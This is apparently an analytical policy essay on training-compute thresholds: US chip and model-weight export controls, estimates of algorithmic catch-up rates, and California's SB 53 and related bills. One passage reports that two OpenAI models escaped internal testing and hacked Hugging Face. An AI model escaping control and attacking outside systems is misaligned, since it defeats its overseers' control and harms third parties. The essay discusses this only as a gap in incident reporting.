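The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls within the Commerce Department, has restricted advanced AI chips since October 2022. It classifies chips by speed, regardless of the size of any training run. In BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the strictest category covers chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 for denser chips. This score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100, at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scores about 15,800.

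A better algorithm lets a buyer do more with a chip without changing the chip's score. The 2025 framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement for these chips to the whole world, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories. In most other places, according to the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), one buyer could receive chips with a combined score of 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

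BIS described quantities such as 1,700 H100s as well below what the most advanced models need. At half their peak speed, 1,700 H100s perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations in a year, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly four years. If methods became four times as efficient, the same chips could match the result of that run in one year. BIS also set larger allocations for approved data-centre companies in each country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, these allocations ran to the end of 2027 and were one generation behind what BIS thought the most advanced models would require.

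The rule's other main control did use training FLOP. For the first time, BIS would have required a licence to export a model's weights, which anyone with enough hardware can copy and run. The control covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations, including models that foreign companies trained on controlled chips. Companies in the US and allied countries would have had an exception, but BIS would usually have refused applications from others. Customers anywhere could still have used the models over the internet.

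### A line tied to open models

BIS set the threshold just above the models of the time. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS did not believe that any existing model met the criteria, but it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. In the rule's text, BIS said it thought compute would identify those models because leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest runs by several multiples each year.

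The line could also move without a new rule. BIS did not control published weights, and it exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* points out, this exemption applied even above 10^26 operations. BIS measured how powerful a model was by the number of operations used to train it, so the rule amounted to

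line = the larger of 10^26 FLOP and the training compute of the largest open-weight model

If a company released an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, every closed model trained with less would become free to export. The reasoning is sensible, since a licence can't keep a capability from a rival who can download it. But the rule compared models by training FLOP, and capability per FLOP varies widely between developers. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP by much better methods would have been free to export even though it was more capable than the open one. An open model trained very efficiently with 10^25 FLOP might match a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26, and BIS would have kept controlling the closed model's weights for no benefit.

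Companies could also build on open models. The rule exempted a closed model made by further training an open one if the extra training was small enough, but law firms reported the limit differently. WilmerHale gave it as 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the original training, whichever was higher. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gave 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent. In a separate provision on data centres, the rule limited fine-tuning of a controlled model to 25 per cent. Under either firm's account, reinforcement learning like that used for DeepSeek's R1-Zero could be exempt, as it can be under the EU's one-third rule.

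### From the Diffusion Rule to the controls of December 2026

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that the official in charge had told enforcement staff not to apply it. The Government Accountability Office examined the announcement at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office found that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although BIS had not submitted it to Congress.

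The Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026 (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). BIS has since formally repealed it, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The repeal removed the 10^26 FLOP threshold for model weights, which BIS had never enforced.

The remaining controls apply to chips and their use. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on exporting certain chips to China and Macau. BIS previously refused licences for these chips by default, but now reviews applications case by case when exporters meet conditions on security, testing and production.

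In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules on remote access, because Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient qualifies as a US-headquartered company. Morrison Foerster gives 19 November as the date the rule took effect, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that it would take effect after 90 days.

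### How much delay a chip control buys

A rival with fewer chips can wait until better methods make up the difference. If the rival has k times less compute than the leader used, and the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year, then

delay in years = ln(k) / ln(g)

For a rival with a tenth of the compute, the delay is 2.1 years if g is 3, one year if g is 10, and about seven months if g is 60. The formula assumes that the rival's supply of chips stays constant and that it learns of new methods immediately. More chips would shorten the delay, and secrecy about methods would lengthen it.

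This conversion always has a value because a real model has already reached the target. Only the size of g is uncertain, and Ho and colleagues estimate it at threefold a year for pre-training up to 2023.

### Scher's estimate of the catch-up rate

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measured g on models released between March 2023 and September 2025 and included post-training. Scher took training compute estimates from Epoch AI's database, corrected a few apparent errors, and left out models whose compute was too uncertain. He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten common benchmarks.

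He then set thresholds on the index at 5, 10, 15 and so on. For each, he picked the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score.

| Index score | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold |
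| 20 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 40 | 6 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold |

The median across all the thresholds was 16-fold a year. Scher also averaged the slopes, giving more weight to thresholds with better data and none to those from 50 upwards, and got 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. That average depends heavily on the threshold of 45, where the trend covers only seven months. Without that threshold, the average falls to about 25-fold, so the median is the better summary of his data.

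As a check, he compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10^23, eleven times less, and did better, which implies that the training compute needed fell at a rate of about 47-fold a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index, so the extra compute needed to run it offset some of the saving in training.

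Scher considered the wider literature and, rather than adopt either headline figure, forecast that the compute needed would fall about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Across that interval, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would be delayed by five months to more than three years.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied by attributing the result to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. He thought their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any competent follower would seem to have made great progress. He suggested separate estimates for catching up with such models and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

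Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, though he still thought the drop in the average was large for two data points. Scher conceded that the data lacked important closed models. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, and including it would have made that trend less steep.

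Shah also thought the method was unreliable because its results varied so widely. With only the most certain compute estimates, the yearly rates ranged from 1.2-fold to 19,000-fold, and one version that included weaker estimates produced a rate above 10^16. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but maintained that the data were still evidence against threefold a year, because most of the rates were well above that.

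Shah and Scher disagreed more fundamentally about reasoning models. Shah thought the estimate was too high because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and newer models do more of their computation when they are used. Scher answered that reasoning training is algorithmic progress, as the Transformer was. Shah replied that training compute used to be a good measure of what a capability cost, but no longer was for reasoning models. Scher thought the cost of use mattered little for dangerous tasks, citing a study in which AI agents developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah expected it to matter for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

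Shah's point is an argument for export controls that restrict chips. A rival who uses less compute to train a model, and compensates by running it longer on each problem, needs more chips to run it. A limit on chips applies to both training and running the model, while a threshold based on training FLOP would miss the compute used to run it.

The two ended up with similar estimates of the size of the effect. Both predicted the least training compute that any model would have needed to reach a score of 65 by 29 September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 in September 2025 after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training.

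| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80 per cent interval (FLOP) | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20-fold |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13-fold |

That date has passed, but the outcome could do little to decide between them, because Shah's interval lies entirely within Scher's. Shah agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of measurement. He added that he was forecasting the benchmark trend, which he expected to overstate real catch-up.

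Part of any catch-up rate comes from followers who train on a stronger model's outputs. Scher deliberately included models trained this way, because followers will use whatever help they can get. The Diffusion Rule placed no new restrictions on access to models over the internet, so it would not have prevented this training.

### Proposals to cap training runs

A cap on training runs would apply to the leaders as well as their rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that Forethought discusses, would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP. This limit is less than twice the compute used to train Chinchilla in 2022 and about a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

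*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how such a regime would work. Governments would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and verify one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models. Barnett, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should at least preserve the option of such a regime, and lists 15 ways they could lose it. He classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because researchers would still know the methods.

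He cites rates of progress from threefold to 60-fold a year and concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the cap as dangerous models needed less compute to train. He also concludes that a cluster too small for anyone to monitor, or in the extreme case a single consumer graphics card, would eventually be enough to train one.

How soon this happens depends heavily on the rate. The table assumes that some dangerous capability first requires 10^27 FLOP and that the requirement then falls at a constant rate. The lowest rate is Patel and Han's.

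| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a run of 10^24 FLOP is enough | Time until one H100 can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 15 years | 25 years |
| 3-fold | 6 years | 10 years |
| 16-fold | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |

In Scher's data, GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index in March 2023, after about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training. If the compute needed to match that score fell at the rate he found for a score of 20, it would have been about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP by July 2025. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have prevented GPT-4 in 2023 but allowed a model of similar measured ability little more than two years later.

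Supporters of caps therefore want to restrict research as well. The draft agreement cites a threefold yearly fall and proposes to ban some AI research, a step it calls "controversial and normally a bad idea". Barnett expects governments would need a restriction like this to hold AI back for more than a few months. He suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which might be practical while few people can advance the frontier. This approach would fail if AI systems could do the research.

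### What scale dependence means for a cap

Forethought argues that a hard cap would be more effective than these proposals assume. If the most important improvements give larger gains in larger runs, as the Transformer did, methods would improve more slowly under a cap than the historical rate implies, and governments would have less reason to ban research.

Scher's catch-up data show rapid progress among models trained with 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, close to the proposed cap, but their developers worked without a cap. They could borrow methods tested in much larger runs and, in some cases, train on the outputs of much larger models. A worldwide cap would end the supply of new and better teacher models, although existing models would remain. Scher's rate is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast developers can reproduce existing capabilities, but it is probably too high for capabilities that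 nobody has reached when the cap begins.

Scale dependence would also make cheating more rewarding, a drawback that Forethought does not discuss. If a new method's advantage grew 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, a government that secretly exceeded the cap by a factor of 100 would get a further sixfold gain from the method on top of the extra compute. The same jump would follow if governments agreed to lift the cap. Scale dependence would therefore make a cap more effective while everyone obeys it, but the cap would need stronger verification.

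Forethought reaches the opposite conclusion about plans that let training runs grow and restrict only research. Its example is AI 2040, a proposal to increase the largest runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035, or about 4.6-fold a year, while slowing progress in algorithms. At 20 tokens per parameter, the final run would need about 18 quadrillion tokens, about 60 times the estimated stock of public text, so developers would have to find new kinds of data or better methods just to use the compute.

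Larger runs would also make good methods easier to find. A method whose advantage grew as the Transformer's did might give a twofold gain at 10^26 FLOP, which researchers could miss if they tuned the method badly. At 10^32 FLOP the gain would be nearly 400-fold, and researchers would notice even a poor implementation. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a clumsy implementation on today's hardware would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100. More compute may also make new kinds of improvement worthwhile. Forethought calls scale dependence moderate evidence that limits on research would fail without limits on compute.

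Both conclusions depend on future improvements resembling the Transformer, but most later changes to its design did not. If most future gains are the same at every scale, a cap will weaken as fast as researchers find them, and restricting research becomes more important to the plan. A government setting a cap now would not know which case applies. To keep the cap safe in both, it would have to measure each year the least compute needed to match the models it most wants to prevent.

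## Keep the compute line, lower it, or replace it

US states do not cap training runs, but their AI safety laws have a similar weakness, because they apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. California's line is 10^26 FLOP. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with less. Some people want to keep the line because it is easy to check, and others want to lower it. Still others would replace it, either by judging models by their abilities or by regulating whole companies.

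### The 10^26 line in state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold, requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

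SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is a general model that developers can adapt to many uses. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. As the National Law Review explains, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, have the most demanding duties.

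The legislature made this line hard to move. According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments removed models below the compute threshold from the bill and raised the revenue figure from $100 million. They also struck out the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended changes every year. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. California would need a new law to designate a smaller model as risky, whereas the European Commission can do so on its own initiative.

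Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicted that the line would catch too many developers as better computing technology and continued investment carried more models over it. McCandlish's disclosure at Anthropic, described below, raises the opposite concern, that the line will miss leading developers. Both can happen, because cheaper chips let a developer with mediocre methods cross the line, while better methods let a leading developer stay below it. Both errors become more common the longer the line stays fixed. The legislature foresaw part of this, finding in the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

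New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier-AI laws too, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models distilled from such a model if their own compute cost more than $5 million, so it would have applied to some models below the $100 million threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how to put SB 53 into practice, describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by it.

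New York's original conditions show how a cost line and a compute line can come to select different models as the price of computation changes. An H100 running at half its peak speed needs about 56 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that costs about $110 million, so the two conditions would have selected nearly the same models. If the price halved, a run would have needed about 1.8 × 10^26 operations to meet the cost condition.

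### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them considerably less, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). He said the models below that level included some that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish, who works on Anthropic's scaling policy and co-wrote the 2020 paper that made scaling laws widely known, added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models take. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected it to speed up as AI does more of the research.

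He later clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the statement. That makes it comparable to the total that SB 53 counts. Some leading models could still be above the line. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He guessed that Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

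Nesov's earlier estimates show how little outsiders could tell about training compute. He had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations in a low-precision format, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. After McCandlish's statement, he halved his estimate of the number of chips. A regulator who relied on public estimates might have assumed that these models were well above 10^26 when some were below it.

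McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, and outsiders can't check his claim. He said that publishing even this much would put Anthropic at some disadvantage to other laboratories, which keep their totals secret. He also said that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, a flattering claim for a company that had listed its shares two weeks earlier. But the statement is also an argument for regulating more of Anthropic's own models, which makes it more credible than a claim that would have reduced the company's obligations.

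Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, not only the size of one training run.

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, but California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the compute line. In August OpenAI asked the state to cover models still in training or evaluation, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That request suggests another cause. Lowering the line might not have made the incident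 reportable anyway, because SB 53 as passed treats loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury.

California's review, published on 18 November, recommends wider incident reporting. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the other proposals. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

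### Sacks's objection and the federal bills

Anthropic has proposed its lower compute line to Congress. The company published two policy frameworks in June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026), and then circulated a draft federal bill based on one of them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the bill's main provisions. Independent evaluators would periodically test developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

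David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the compute line in October. He wrote in a post that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive had appealed for federal legislation, Sacks argued that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so the rule could protect the companies it was meant to restrain (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). EconoTimes puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed line.

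The hundredfold gap is accurate for the largest runs, such as the one that produced GPT-6 Astra. But if some frontier Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, they were less than ten times above the proposed line, and the hundredfold figure is misleading as a measure of abilities. Sacks defines the frontier by compute, while McCandlish defines it by what models can do. The two definitions covered roughly the same models when every developer got similar results from each FLOP.

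Sacks has a better point about cost. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $11 million at $2 per H100-hour, which many startups could raise. Applying the line only to large developers would answer much of this objection. If the bill used SB 53's definition of a large developer, a startup with $60 million in revenue would be exempt, however much compute it used. But if its revenue doubled every year, it would pass $500 million in about three years, so "eventually" is fair for some startups.

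Critics on the other side consider the draft too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft falls well short of the rival FRONTIER Act and might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. A lower compute line brings more models under a law, but the benefit depends on what the law requires.

In November, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on two other proposals before Congress, a revised FRONTIER Act and a new SAFE AI Act. The revised FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train more powerful successors. A threshold based on one model's training FLOP is a poor way to detect that risk, because a company could use a fairly small model to automate its research.

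### One model under eight rules

To compare the choices, suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue spends about $56 million to train a model using a total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The model is as capable as the best available.

| Rule | Does it cover the model? | Conversion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw line at 10^26 FLOP | No | None |
| Raw line at 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Scale-down, once, to choose the figure |
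| 10^26 FLOP, lowered every year as methods improve | Depends on the rate | Scale-down, repeated |
| A tenth of the largest known run | No | None to apply it |
| 10^26 effective FLOP | Depends on the test and the reference method | Scale-up, for every model |
| Limit on pre-training loss | Depends on how much of its ability comes from post-training | None |
| Capability tests | Yes, if the tests work | None |
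| Company revenue or spending | Yes | None |

### Keeping a cheap filter

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for a line based on raw training compute, in the paper that also proposed a safety buffer for post-training. They said training compute was the best available measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look. It is correlated with capabilities and risks, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. It also tracks cost, so a high line exempts most small developers.

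They wanted regulators to use the compute line only as a first filter. A developer whose model crossed it would have to notify the authorities and evaluate the model, and the results would determine which precautions the developer had to take. On this view, the filter can make some mistakes, provided they are rare or the regulator has another way to reach the models the filter misses.

Failing to cover the model in the example is a serious problem, because it is as capable as any on the market. If it were an exception, California could deal with it separately. But McCandlish's statement suggests that such models were normal for at least one leading company in 2026, and SB 53 has no other way to cover them. The compute filter is still easy to apply and verify, but it no longer identifies that company's most capable models.

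The argument for keeping the threshold at 10^26 is partly about consistency. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that if five or ten more states write their own definitions of frontier AI, developers will face a patchwork that is hard to comply with, and suggests that states align their definitions with national and international standards. That is a reason for states to use the same definition, but it doesn't show that 10^26 is the right figure. The EU already uses 10^25, so lowering the threshold would bring US law closer to an existing standard.

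### Whether GPT-5 was a passing dip

A defender of the present line could hope that the problem is temporary. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because reasoning training offered large gains for little compute. If that was a one-off, larger training runs would soon put the leading models back above the line.

There was good reason to expect the dip to end. At its 2025 growth rate, the compute for reasoning training would have caught up with pre-training in less than half a year, and further increases would then have noticeably raised total training compute. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, and the estimate of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra fits this.

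The dip was therefore temporary for OpenAI's largest runs, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that the broader pattern continued. More than a year after GPT-5, a leading company was still releasing models below 10^26 FLOP that advanced the frontier. Nesov guesses from published loss curves that one of them, Opus 5.0, might even have used less compute than the older Opus 4.8. That would make commercial sense, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for millions of customers. A company therefore has a reason to apply each improvement in its methods to a smaller model as well as a larger one.

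The size of a company's largest training run may therefore still be a good guide to whether the company is at the frontier, but a poor guide to which of its models are. Under SB 53, one run above 10^26 FLOP already makes a company a frontier developer, but it has to publish transparency reports only for its frontier models. A modest amendment could keep the compute line for identifying companies and require reports for all their models that are about as capable as their largest ones. This would cover the model in the example if its developer had also trained a larger one.

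### Lowering the line or indexing it

Anthropic's figure of 10^25 FLOP covers the example by a wide margin. Whether the figure is right depends on the least compute that current methods need to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 (a scale-down conversion). Nobody has published that measurement at this scale. Progress in methods would justify a tenfold cut after one year if the rate is tenfold a year, after 2.1 years if it is threefold, and after 5.1 years if it is 1.57-fold, the rate from Patel and Han's experiments. The proposal is therefore either about right already or several years early.

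If the line is too low, some additional developers have to file reports, but if it is too high, the state misses models that could cause great harm. When the duties are light, this is a reason to err on the low side. That reason is weaker when the line triggers audits or a licence, and Sacks's concern about fixed costs then matters more.

A legislature could also write the decline into the law:

line after t years = 10^26 / g^t

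where g is the yearly improvement in methods. SB 53 was signed about 1.2 years before December 2026. With g at 1.57 the line would now be 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the model in the example. With g at 3 it would be 2.7 × 10^25, and with g at 10 it would be 6.3 × 10^24, and both would cover the model. A legislature that wrote g into a statute would have to choose among estimates that still differ this much, and after five years the choice would matter far more. The line would be about 10^25 FLOP at the lowest rate and 10^21 at the highest, which would bring in models that no sensible regulator would worry about. It would be safer to require a new measurement every year and let the Department of Technology propose the figure.

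Tying the line to the largest run avoids estimating g, but works badly in this case. A tenth of GPT-6 Astra's compute is about 10^26 FLOP, which is already California's line. The line would then rise as the largest runs grew, and efficient models would fall further below it.

Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory Cohere For AI, criticised fixed thresholds in her 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments were overestimating how well anyone could predict which abilities appear at which scale. One of her examples was Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model from 2023, which performed worse than Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model released a year later. By the 6ND formula, Llama 3 also took about a fifth as much compute to train. One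 comparison doesn't establish how common such reversals are, but the Claude disclosure makes her warning look better founded than it did in 2024.

Hooker recommended thresholds that move with the models released each year, and a risk index that combines compute with other measures. A moving threshold based only on compute would have the same weakness as the index tied to the largest run, because an efficient model still ranks low when models are ranked by FLOP. Her combined index could handle the example, but regulators would have to agree on what to include and how to weight each part.

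### Counting effective compute

A law could keep the figure of 10^26 but count effective FLOP instead of raw FLOP, measured against 2025 methods. The model in the example would be covered if its methods gave more than a twofold gain. The implied training run would be plausible, since a run of 10^26 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter needs only about 18 trillion tokens, well within the estimated supply of text.

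As with any effective-compute rule, though, the result would depend on which test is used. Epoch AI's multiplier for reasoning training alone ranges from 1 to 100, which would put this model anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^27 effective FLOP, so it could fall below or above the line.

Heim and Koessler's reasons for preferring raw compute count against an effective-compute rule. A developer can't be sure how good a new method is until it has trained something with it. To check the multiplier, an inspector would need access to closely guarded methods and more training runs using the reference method. Unlike a raw count, an effective-compute rule would also give a company a reason to hide a better algorithm from the regulator, because disclosing it would raise the company's own total.

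The reference would become harder to use each year, because fewer models would still use methods close to those of 2025. The government would have to keep updating it.

Heim and Koessler's safety buffer is a more practical use of a conversion. A legislature could estimate once how much post-training usually adds, lower the raw compute line by that factor and apply the same line to everyone. No company would then have to argue over the multiplier for its own model. If the factor were wrong, the line would cover too few models or too many, as any line might, and the next review could correct the factor.

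### Testing abilities

Capability tests measure what a model can do, which is the actual concern, regardless of how efficiently it was trained. A regulator who tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon doesn't need to know how many FLOP its training took, or would have taken with older methods. The joint 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind recommended going beyond training compute in this way.

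Nobody can fully test a model until it is finished, so the test results may come too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use. The tests can also badly underestimate a model's abilities if the testers use poor prompts or tools, as Anthropic admitted about some of its early assessments. Someone also has to decide which of the thousands of new models to test, and a low raw-compute line is useful for that even to people who distrust compute as a measure of risk.

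Leading companies have recently discussed pre-training loss as a simpler measure of progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that each laboratory adopt limits based partly on loss, and not pass each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. A limit on loss needs no conversion to compute, and a model that used efficient methods to reach the limit with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would count the same as one that needed 10^27 FLOP.

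But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and he sees it as more useful for research than as a basis for limits. If the model in the example owed its abilities mainly to reasoning training, it could stay within the limit and still be among the most capable in the world. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text for their results to be comparable. In a law, loss would work better as an early warning during pre-training than as the only test.

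California is trying to increase its supply of independent testers. The governor's announcement describes two recently signed bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. *Trust but Verify* likewise calls for the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. It argues that companies have most of the technical expertise and should design their own safety practices, while government needs the means to check what they report. Until there are enough of these organisations, a law that relied only on capability tests would in practice depend on the companies' own results.

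### Regulating companies

Another answer is to identify the developers and cover all their important models. As Reason Foundation describes it, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would apply to any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. The bill would almost certainly cover the company in the example, since the model alone cost $56 million and its research would have cost much more.

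A spending test also counts research compute, which a compute total for a single model leaves out. A company that spends heavily on experiments is likely to be near the frontier even if its products are small. If AI systems begin to do most of this research, a company's total spending on compute may become a better warning sign than the size of any model it releases. Accountants can check spending from invoices, without any conversion or access to secret methods.

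The main gap is in the coverage of small companies. If a startup with $60 million in revenue trained the same model, SB 53's large-developer test would not cover it, and neither would Anthropic's line if it used the same definition. Michigan's test would cover the startup only if it had spent $100 million in total. A lower compute line for everyone would cover it, but would also impose the burden that Sacks objects to. The November proposals would go further than Anthropic's, since baseline standards for "all AI companies" would have no size limit if the legislature took the phrase literally.

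The burden could be much smaller if crossing the line triggered few obligations by itself. A developer above 10^25 FLOP might only have to notify the state, report its compute total and submit the results of a short set of tests, with audits and security requirements reserved for models that did well on dangerous tasks. This is close to the role that Heim and Koessler gave to compute thresholds in 2024. The line would cover the startup's model as well as the large company's. If it were a few times too low, developers of harmless models would have some extra paperwork.

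*Trust but Verify* counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. The state will make that choice soon. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due on 1 January, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will start working with the legislature that month to carry out the November proposals, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford.
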